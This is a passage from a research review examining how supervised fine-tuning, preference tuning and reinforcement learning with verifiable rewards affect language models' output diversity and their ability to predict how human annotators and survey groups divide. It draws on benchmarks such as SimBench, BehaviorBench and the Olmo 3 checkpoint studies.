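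Ordinary models also benefited when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of this exploratory reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training. A similar prompt might help a model consider annotators who would reject its preferred label. However, every question in these tests has a correct answer, so the results concern the models' confidence rather than their predictions of disagreement.

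### Reasons for several labels in one text

Reasoning text can contain arguments for labels that the model ends up rejecting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, give an example in which R1 is asked how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming himself. R1's text gives reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" and describes the first two as possible, but the final answer is "accomplished", which doesn't show this uncertainty.

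Their method recovers these arguments in three steps. First, a language model lists the statements that support or oppose each label. Then software divides the original reasoning into clauses and other short units of meaning. Finally, the method replaces each listed statement with the closest passage from the original, which removes invented or loosely paraphrased reasons. On a sample of reasoning about inference items, this raised the average similarity to a trained annotator's selections from 0.68 to 0.81.

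Other language models' label rankings were closer to people's when the models were given these arguments than when they were given no explanations or explanations written separately for each label. Supporting arguments were more informative than opposing ones. R1's reasoning therefore contains useful information about alternative labels, at least on inference and common-sense questions. The test measured how the labels were ranked, so it doesn't show that R1 can estimate how large a minority is.

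### Choosing among several attempts

A model might predict disagreement better if it made several attempts and kept the best. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested this for a shared task on annotator disagreement. They had Qwen3-32B predict a label distribution ten times for each item, with reasoning each time, and used a language model to grade each step of the reasoning. They kept the prediction whose reasoning was graded highest, a method called best-of-N sampling.

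| Dataset | One attempt | Best-graded of ten | Average of ten | Closest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Inference | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The figures are distances from the human distribution, so lower is better, and their scales differ between datasets. Choosing the best-graded reasoning barely changed these distances, though the same method raised accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 14% and 18%. Averaging all ten predictions reduced the distance by 8% to 9%. Some improvement was guaranteed, because under these measures the averaged prediction cannot be further from the human distribution than the ten predictions are on average.

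The last column shows the result of choosing the prediction closest to the human labels, which requires knowing those labels in advance. This exaggerates what a practical method could achieve, because the best of ten predictions will be fairly close partly by luck. Still, the model often produced a much better prediction than the one the grader chose.

Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and logic may be responsible. They noticed that the model reasoned more vaguely on the disagreement tasks and wrote about ten times as much on competition mathematics problems. But they did not compare models with different training. Grading each step may also suit disagreement poorly regardless of training, because a model can argue soundly for two readings of a post without estimating how many people hold each one. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives produced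 a small but statistically significant improvement, so its default reasoning evidently left out something useful that the prompt partly restored.

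## Diversity measured after each training stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. The checkpoints immediately before and after RLVR share a base model, a size and all their earlier training, so researchers can compare them to see what RLVR changed. Most of the pairs in Ni and colleagues' study had different training histories. In Olmo 3, Ai2's openly released model family, answers lost most of their variety when the model learned to imitate other models' text, and RLVR changed it very little. Other 2026 studies find that RLVR can greatly reduce the variety of solutions to mathematics problems, so the Olmo 3 result doesn't hold for every model.

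Comparing checkpoints still can't show that the reward alone caused a change, because the training data also change between stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes this limitation of its own measurements of OLMo-2, an earlier Ai2 model.

### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Apart from the base model, they belong to three lines:

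- **Think** writes a chain of thought before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples of reasoning text from two other reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B. DPO and RLVR follow.
- **Instruct** answers immediately. It starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and goes through SFT again, on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning text from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then has its own DPO stage and the same kind of RLVR as Think.
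- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Ai2 applied RLVR directly to the base model, making separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a mixture of tasks. According to the model report, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 also removed material from the RL-Zero data that overlapped with the base model's earlier training.

None of the three lines used a KL penalty during RLVR.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summarising news articles to solving mathematics problems and discussing contested topics. They deleted any chain of thought and compared only the final answers. Their main measure uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If eᵢ is the embedding of answer i, the diversity of the answers to a prompt is

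D = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] over all 120 pairs of answers

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. D is 0 when all the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 1 when they are unrelated.

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
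| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The checkpoint that Instruct started from had already lost 62% of its diversity, and SFT reduced that loss to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources in Instruct's training data. They did not vary the number of sources while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

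### Answers on contested topics

The task closest to human label variation is PRISM, a set of prompts that Karouzos and colleagues use to test whether a model imposes one perspective on contested topics. The next table compares diversity on PRISM and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Checkpoint | PRISM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Think after SFT | 0.100 | 0.061 |
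| Think after DPO | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Think after RLVR | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.141 | 0.105 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.096 | 0.141 |
| Instruct after RLVR | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.393 | 0.154 |

Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, almost all of it during SFT. By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model amounted to 4.6 distinct answers, and 16 from Think amounted to 1.6. Karouzos and colleagues argue that text from only two models can't represent the range of perspectives these prompts call for. But Instruct, which had more varied sources, also ended up 78% below the base model.

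The mathematics version of RL-Zero kept 96% of the base model's diversity on PRISM. This was the experiment's closest test of whether verifiable rewards for mathematics make a model's answers to contested questions more alike, and it showed almost no effect.

However, RL-Zero may have kept its diversity partly because training had changed it little. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the RL-Zero versions answered between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) excluded the base model and two RL-Zero checkpoints from its analysis because only 7% to 17% of their responses were valid. But longer training on code raised one RL-Zero version's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its correct programs still differed in structure almost as much as the base model's.

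Some of the variety that SFT removes is error. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss in diversity on mathematics remained, but less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval did. PRISM has no answer key, so they couldn't make the same correction there. An unknown part of its 78% loss may be the disappearance of rambling or irrelevant replies from a base model that had never learned to answer questions.

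### How much imitation explains

Think's SFT stage is relevant because four of the five reasoning models in Ni and colleagues' comparison also learned by imitating R1, without RLVR of their own. If those four models' answers vary too little, imitation is a more likely cause than any reward they received.

A second measurement of Olmo 3 also suggests that RLVR has little further effect on diversity after SFT and DPO. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Olmo 3 Think gave its most common solution in 70.2% of responses after DPO and 70.1% after RLVR.

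The same pattern appears in OLMo-2, which Ai2 released before R1 and so did not train on R1's text. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) drew ten responses per prompt from each of OLMo-2's four checkpoints. They showed the responses one after another to a separate language model and measured how well it could predict the last one. If the responses repeat each other, the last is easy to predict and the diversity score is low. The score also accounts for how plausible each response is, so random text doesn't count as diverse.

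| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in diversity and RLVR for less than 3%. Khoriaty and colleagues stopped each response after 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so the scores cover only the beginning of longer answers. But the result suggests that SFT can make answers more alike even when the examples contain no text from R1.

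These findings support the view that imitation, rather than RLVR, causes most of the loss of diversity. They don't explain why Ni and colleagues' reasoning models predicted disagreement less well than preference-tuned models. Instruct, which is closer to an ordinary preference-tuned chat model, finished with slightly less diversity than Think. If the same is true of other models, a distilled model's answers won't necessarily vary less than those of its preference-tuned counterpart. Ni and colleagues' sampled results are consistent with this, since the reasoning models usually did better on contested items.

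RLVR may also have reduced Think's diversity indirectly. R1 learned to reason partly through RLVR, so if that made its text more uniform, Think would have picked up the uniformity during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little diversity from Think because SFT had already removed so much. The same reasoning applies to RLVR, so the small change at the last stage doesn't show how much RLVR would have removed from a model with more diversity left.

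### Answers without a chain of thought

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because it reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. They gave it an empty chain of thought, which made it answer immediately. Diversity on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, far below the base model's 0.408.

Removing the reasoning roughly doubled diversity on all three summarisation tasks, according to the paper's detailed results, although the paper reports that it did not restore diversity on any task. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323. Average diversity on the other 12 tasks stayed at 0.118. The summaries also became much worse. A language model acting as judge preferred Think's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it. Some of the added diversity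 may come from the summaries having different flaws.

On contested topics, then, Think's answers are about equally uniform with and without a chain of thought, so developers could not restore the lost variety by switching the reasoning off. Training Think to reason may still have caused the loss, since the loss followed SFT on reasoning text.

### RLVR and solutions to mathematics problems

RLVR made answers more alike in one part of the Olmo 3 experiment. In the Instruct line, it reduced diversity on GSM8K from 0.141 to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. Most of this loss came from correct answers becoming more alike. Their diversity fell from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%.

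Other studies found larger effects. *DyJR* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on mathematics and collected 16 solutions to each of 50 problems. A language model grouped the solutions by mathematical strategy, ignoring differences in wording and order of calculation. The trained model used at least two strategies on 12% of the problems, down from 78% before training. The count includes strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the lost strategies may not have been worth keeping.

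Some correct solutions disappear as well. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports fewer kinds of solution after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems, out of 128, that the model could solve in several ways fell from 73 to 22.

This may seem to conflict with the odds formula for reinforcement learning, under which equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, attribute the difference to the small number of responses a model writes at each training step. One correct solution will appear more often than another by chance, and training then makes the more frequent one more likely to appear again, while a solution that stops appearing can't earn any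 reward.

They simulated this with groups of 8 to 32 responses per step and two kinds of solution that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that it would appear less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 steps. The same process could make a model stop giving one of the labels for a contested post, even if the verifier accepted both "yes" and "no".

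The model may still be able to produce the solutions it has lost. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could measure the share a model found in 320 attempts. In Qwen2.5-3B, this share fell from 33.7% at step 50 of RLVR to 11.1% at step 275, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%.

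The model had mostly stopped making the first moves that led to the missing solutions. When Zhou and Li gave it the first number and operation for a group of solutions it rarely tried, it completed a solution from that group 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8%. Similarly, a model that overlooks one reading of a hateful post might be able to follow that reading if the prompt introduced it, although an experiment on a puzzle can't establish this.

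### Why RLVR narrows some models more than others

Part of the difference arises because Think began RLVR with much less diversity to lose. Its diversity on GSM8K was 0.052 at that point, compared with 0.141 for Instruct. Zhou and Li found a similar contrast in the first calculation of each solution, which became less varied when Qwen base models went straight to RLVR but stayed varied in Olmo 3 models that had been through SFT and DPO first.

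RL-Zero and the model in *DyJR* both started RLVR from a base model, but only the *DyJR* model lost most of its variety, so the starting point can't explain everything. How much training changed each model is a more promising explanation. RLVR raised the *DyJR* model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 18.6% to 29.8%, while most RL-Zero versions barely improved on GSM8K.

On Countdown, the measured effect of RLVR depended on the length of training. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B found only 9.7% of the valid solutions, because it seldom produced an answer in the required format. The share rose for the first 50 steps, then fell to 11.1% by the final checkpoint. Comparing only the base model with the final checkpoint would show a slight increase and miss the later loss. Comparisons of RL-Zero with its base model could conceal a similar rise and fall. *Understanding Diversity Collapse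 in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also attributes the loss to training for too long. But the number of steps alone does not reliably predict the loss, since the two RL-Zero versions that Ai2 trained for longer kept at least as much diversity on PRISM as the shorter runs on the same subjects.

The KL penalty explains less. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving it out allowed RLVR to bring back some of the answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed in Think. The model in the *DyJR* run was also trained without the penalty, yet it lost most of its strategies. Li and colleagues used a penalty and still found that RLVR reduced embedding diversity by 29% in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 27% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. These experiments differ in too many ways to show whether a penalty helps, but leaving it out is clearly not enough to preserve diversity.

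The training data and the measurements also differ. Ai2 trained Think on general conversation, instruction following, mathematics and code, whereas the *DyJR* run used only mathematics. Karouzos and colleagues compared final answers, so they would miss a model that reached similar answers through fewer lines of reasoning.

### Diversity and the prediction of disagreement

None of these experiments had a model predict how annotators would divide, and a model can give varied answers without being able to do so. For example, a model that answered "yes" half the time and "no" half the time for every Gab post would give no indication of which posts people disagree about. A model that correctly predicted the share of annotators choosing each label would show no diversity, because it would state the same share each time it was asked about a post.

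Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of whether two answers disagree. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of chatbot responses were in meaning. The ratings correlated with embedding similarity at only 0.417, or 0.606 when the researchers used the same embedding model to match the responses sentence by sentence. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model, so the correlation for theirs may be higher or lower.

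Karouzos and colleagues' own test for contradictions uses a separate model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers contradicted each other almost as much as the base model's did, even though they had become much more alike by the main, embedding-based measure. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions came from different points of view or from incoherence.

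Lost diversity more directly affects label distributions estimated by sampling. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think nearly always gave the same answer. Sixteen labels from such a model would provide little more information about disagreement than one. SimBench, a benchmark of how groups of people answer questions, tests predictions of disagreement more directly and includes OLMo-2 models.

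## Larger tests of predicting how groups of people answer

SimBench tests how well models predict the way groups of people answered thousands of survey and experiment questions. OLMo-2's scores changed very little after RLVR, the last stage of its training, and the reasoning model R1 scored slightly higher than V3. Base models differed more from tuned models of all kinds. Tuned models predicted better on questions where people agree and worse where they disagree, so preference tuning may have drawbacks of its own. However, part of that pattern could come from base models spreading their predictions more evenly across answers.

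### How SimBench scores a prediction

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 existing datasets and tested 45 models. The questions come from opinion surveys on several continents, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Only a few of the datasets, such as ChaosNLI and DICES, resemble annotation. DICES covers the safety of chatbot conversations. One set of 7,167 questions concerns broad populations, such as American crowd-workers, and another set of 6,343 concerns narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

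The score compares a model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 · (1 − d/d₀)

Here d is the total variation distance between the predicted and human shares, and d₀ is the same distance for the uniform guess. On a yes-or-no question, this distance is the gap between the two "yes" shares. If people split 80/20, a uniform guess is off by 30 percentage points. A prediction of 70/30 is off by 10, so it scores 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the model did worse than the uniform guess. The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because d₀ is then zero, so Hu and colleagues replace d₀ with its average over the dataset.

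Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models do.

### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

R1 scored 34.52. V3-0324, an updated version of V3, scored 32.89 without a chain of thought and 33.16 with one. The difference between R1 and V3-0324 without a chain of thought is statistically significant but small. R1's predictions were off by 21.1 percentage points on average and V3-0324's by 21.6. A reasoning model can therefore predict group answers as well as a closely related chat model, at least on average.

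This is compatible with the findings of Ni and colleagues, whose clearest result concerned contested items. On the main SimBench questions, a uniform guess is off by 33.5 points on average, so most of them have a clear favourite answer. R1 could do better on those and worse on the rest without the overall score showing it.

Hu and colleagues also changed how much four models reasoned:

| Model | Change | Score with less reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
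|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low to high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning off, then on with a 4,000-token budget | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chain of thought added | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | Chain of thought added | 32.89 | 33.16 |

They suggest that deliberation is too rational to match answers that people often give by rule of thumb. The results show two small gains and two small losses, which give this explanation little support. However, the results do indicate that more reasoning at the time of answering does not reliably improve such predictions.

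Reasoning models' scores fell more when the prompt named a demographic group. R1 scored 3.79 points lower than it did for the general population on the same questions, while V3 scored 1.27 lower. Claude scored 4.61 lower with reasoning and 3.13 lower without. But GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 3.94 lower. Hu and colleagues had also chosen questions on which groups differ unusually widely.

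Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated positively with scores on a competition mathematics test (0.48) and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94). Eight models are too few to estimate the first correlation precisely, and stronger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests. Still, these figures would be hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematical training generally makes models much worse at predicting how groups answer.

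### OLMo-2 after each stage

The OLMo-2 checkpoints are the closest thing in SimBench to a before-and-after test of RLVR. The final checkpoint, which Ai2 released as "Instruct", comes after RLVR.

| Size | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Change from DPO to RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 | −1.74 |
| 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 | +0.17 |
| 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 | −1.48 |

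RLVR increased the average error by at most half a percentage point. DPO had much larger effects, lowering the 7B model's score by 8 points and raising the 13B model's by 30. The SFT versions at 7B and 13B did worse than a uniform guess, so they may simply have been bad at writing sensible percentages, and DPO may have corrected this in the larger model.

The drop from the base model to SFT is harder to interpret because the two scores differ in method as well as training. Hu and colleagues read each base model's distribution from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The SFT, DPO and RLVR scores all come from stated percentages, so comparisons among them don't have this problem.

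RLVR therefore probably changed OLMo-2's overall accuracy little. This finding covers only one developer's recipe, in which RLVR followed preference tuning, and it can't be extended to the much longer reinforcement learning that produced R1. The breakdown by level of disagreement compares base models with tuned ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of RLVR from that of earlier stages. A researcher could run the DPO and RLVR checkpoints on the public benchmark and compare their errors on contested questions alone, which would be a more direct test than any of the published averages.

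### Questions that unite or divide people

Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by entropy. Where people agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. The base models did better on more divided questions.

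Ni and colleagues found that preference-tuned models usually predicted contested labels better than reasoning models did, but they compared tuned models only with other tuned models, so both kinds may have lost some of the base model's ability to do this. SimBench can't show which training stage is responsible for any such loss, because its tuned models had been through various mixtures of SFT, preference training and, in some cases, RLVR.

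Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the mode-seeking objective of reinforcement learning, an explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. The same pattern could also arise without any difference in what the models know about disagreement. Suppose one model predicts 55/45 for every question and another predicts 90/10:

| Human split | Error of the 55/45 model | Error of the 90/10 model |
|---|---|---|
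| 95/5 | 40 points | 5 points |
| 60/40 | 5 points | 30 points |

The second model does better where people agree and the first does better where they divide, although neither can distinguish the two questions. Base models made flatter predictions than tuned models on average, so they share some of the first model's advantage on divisive questions. As with Ni and colleagues' contested set, variance correlation would help to separate hedging from an ability to identify divisive questions.

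The correlation of −0.94 also describes averages over groups of questions, which vary much less than individual results. Hu and colleagues' regression on individual questions accounted for about 17% of the variation in error, even after allowing for differences between datasets and between models.

### Separating two effects of tuning

Tuning raised the average score by 4.72 points, even though it lowered scores on divided questions. To explain this, Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. They used the entropy of the model's prediction as the intermediate variable.

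One regression estimates that tuning reduces this entropy by 0.11. Another estimates that, with tuning held constant, a prediction with one more unit of entropy scores 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, a loss of about 1.74 points through narrower predictions. The remaining, direct effect is a gain of 6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues think comes from better instruction following. Together they make up the total:

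6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72

The estimate fits the idea that tuned models understand the task better but overstate the size of majorities. It is less secure as a causal claim, because mediation analysis assumes that nothing else influences both the entropy and the score. The method of obtaining the distribution may well influence both, and it changed along with the training. When Hu and colleagues read tuned models' distributions from token probabilities instead of asking for percentages, the scores were far lower and often well below zero. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from the change in method.

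### Answering as a person or estimating the shares

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested base and tuned models with two methods, using 59 economics questions from a Pew survey of Americans. The tests covered the whole population and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. In "emulation", the model answered repeatedly in its own words as a survey participant, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In "estimation", the model stated what share of people would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance, so lower is better.

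| Model | Estimation: base | Estimation: tuned | Emulation: base | Emulation: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The tuned version of the largest model is Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. A uniform guess had a distance of 0.271. Tuned models were much worse at emulation because their answers were too alike, even at a high temperature of 1.5. In estimation, where the models stated the shares, the tuned versions did better in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model tested only on estimation, had the lowest distance, 0.142.

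Tuning can thus make a model's own answers more uniform without making it worse at estimating other people's. Much of the apparent conflict between studies of tuned models may come from comparing these two tasks, as Grief-Albert and colleagues argue. Ni and colleagues' main results concern estimation, where tuning as a whole seems to help. But the Pew results are averages over 59 questions. They aren't broken down by level of disagreement, and they don't isolate the effect of RLVR either.

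The two tasks also differ in how models represent demographic groups. When base models answered as participants, the differences between groups were about 70% of their real size. Tuned models produced differences roughly twice the real size, which suggests that they were reproducing stereotypes. A model that shows more variation between groups is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

### Predicting an individual's next choice

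In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict individuals' responses. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, a participant sees "seaplane" and presses a key to say whether it is an English word. The model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to the response the person gave.

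The measure is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(probability of the actual response), which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. If 60% of people say "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.85, although both models favour the majority answer.

Base models had a lower loss than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models adapted to handle images. These are small effects by the usual conventions. Overconfidence can't fully explain the difference, because the post-trained models were also less accurate at choosing the most likely response. The gap has grown in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5 for the instruction-tuned versions.

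Reasoning models did slightly worse than instruction-tuned ones, by 0.03, as we would expect if training on right answers made models less human-like. But this difference is small compared with the effect that both kinds of model share, and the reasoning models had also been through other training, including imitation. The comparison therefore supports a claim about post-training in general and is at most weak evidence about RLVR.

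*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a related change in dialogue. Base models predicted human replies about as well as their own text, while instruction-tuned models predicted human replies much less well than their own.

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar and colleagues, 2026) as finding the opposite of Binz and colleagues in one setting. However, Guiomar and colleagues studied extended reasoning on a task that involves gathering evidence, whereas Binz and colleagues compared models before and after training. Binz and colleagues also scored each response directly from the transcript, without letting the models write a chain of thought first. Post-training could make a model's immediate predictions less human-like even if reasoning made its behaviour on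 another task more human-like.

Post-training can improve a model's match with people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on responses from earlier psychology experiments. On new tasks, it predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. What a model learns to imitate or maximise evidently matters more than whether it is trained further.

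### The spread of answers in 2026 models

Newer models still understate how much people vary. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks, such as predicting a player's next move in an economic game or a person's answer to a personality question. For nine of the tasks, it combined a model's predictions for many people and compared the resulting distribution with the real one. The table gives the standard deviation of a model's predictions and the error in their average, both as fractions of the human standard deviation.

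| Model | Spread relative to people's | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 |

GPT-4.1 is the only GPT model tested that does not reason, yet its spread is almost the same as that of the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence against reasoning training as the main cause of the narrowness, although the two models differ in many other ways.

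Good prediction of individuals would also produce some narrowing. If the information about each person explains 36% of the variance in people's answers, the best single guesses will have a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the answers, because the guesses leave out the unexplained variance. Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread in the table and ranked first of the 20 models at predicting individuals, while Centaur had nearly the full human spread and ranked 18th. A low ratio therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model represents people as agreeing.

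BehaviorBench also compares two training methods more closely, using SFT and DPO versions of Socrates, a family of 8B Llama and 14B Qwen models fine-tuned on social-science survey data. The DPO versions predicted individuals better in all 16 comparisons. The SFT versions came closer to the human distribution in 12 of 18, with one tie. Training on preferred and rejected answers may therefore improve a model's predictions of individuals while making its overall distribution of answers less like a population's. Neither version involves RLVR, so this kind of trade-off does not require a verifiable reward.

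### Reasoning in simulated negotiations

Andric distinguishes a "solver", which looks for the best move, from a "sampler", which reproduces the range of things people might plausibly do. In three scenarios, he had groups of language-model agents negotiate over regulations for up to 15 turns. If they failed to agree, an authority decided. Four families of models played each scenario 15 times with reasoning off, and the three that offered a reasoning mode also played each scenario with reasoning on.

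Only one of the 315 negotiations ended in agreement, and reasoning was off in that one. Agreement was possible, since 141 of 180 negotiations succeeded when each agent kept structured notes on concessions and open issues. A simple scripted agent that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 attempts.

Reasoning did change how the agents negotiated. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning on softened their positions in 93% of runs and never followed the same sequence of moves twice, but all 15 runs ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning on made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run, and their runs also all ended without agreement. A researcher who checked only for variety would accept only the DeepSeek agents, despite the identical outcomes.

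The experiment can't show whether reasoning makes models worse samplers, because they had almost no room to get worse. It also has no matching human negotiations, so Andric relies on evidence from other settings, such as real negotiations over American regulations, about a third of which reach full consensus. People might agree less often in his scenarios, where holding out carried no penalty, but they would be unlikely to fail to agree almost every time.

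### Systems trained on annotators' labels

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, the shared task that Ruiz and colleagues entered. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of annotators' labels for each item, the label each annotator would give, or both.

The team PromotionGo ranked first at predicting label distributions on the irony dataset, which covers short exchanges in nine languages. It built its system on XLM-R, a multilingual text model from 2019 that writes no chain of thought, and enlarged the training data, for example by swapping words. This result agrees with Ni and colleagues' finding that small models trained on vote shares often beat much larger models given few or no vote shares.

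Several teams gave large language models information about individual annotators. Opt-ICL trained a model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then fine-tuned it for each task and filled the prompt with as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible. DeMeVa used ten earlier labels per annotator. Both predicted each annotator's label and combined the predictions into a distribution, so the predicted disagreement came from differences between annotators rather than from the model varying its own answer. The McMaster team gave a smaller model the annotators' demographic details, of which nationality and ethnicity helped most.

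The systems differ in too many ways for the competition to isolate the effect of any training method. But Leonardelli and colleagues' irony task shows that a model that has learned from how annotators voted can predict disagreement well without reasoning.

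## Training experiments that change the prompts or the reward

The most direct way to test a cause is to start several training runs from one checkpoint and change only the prompts or the reward. In one such experiment, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics made a model slightly worse at staying in character, while training it to imitate worked solutions made it much worse. In other experiments, models trained with verifiable rewards for accurate confidence or a realistic spread of answers did better on those measures than models rewarded only for correct answers. None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics and then tested how well it predicts how annotators split over a label.

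### Role-play after training on mathematics

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, some with SFT on worked solutions and others with RLVR. In some runs, each prompt also assigned the model a persona drawn at random from a varied pool. The study then measured how consistently each copy kept to a persona on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark scored from 1 to 5, and how accurately it solved harder mathematics problems, averaged over 16 personas not used in training.

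| Training | Personas in training prompts | Role-play consistency | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 3.19 | 42.5% |
| SFT on original solutions | No | 2.53 | 34.6% |
| SFT on original solutions | Yes | 2.88 | 34.2% |
| SFT on solutions rewritten in character | Yes | 3.31 | 37.4% |
| RLVR | No | 3.06 | 46.8% |
| RLVR | Yes | 3.41 | 47.1% |

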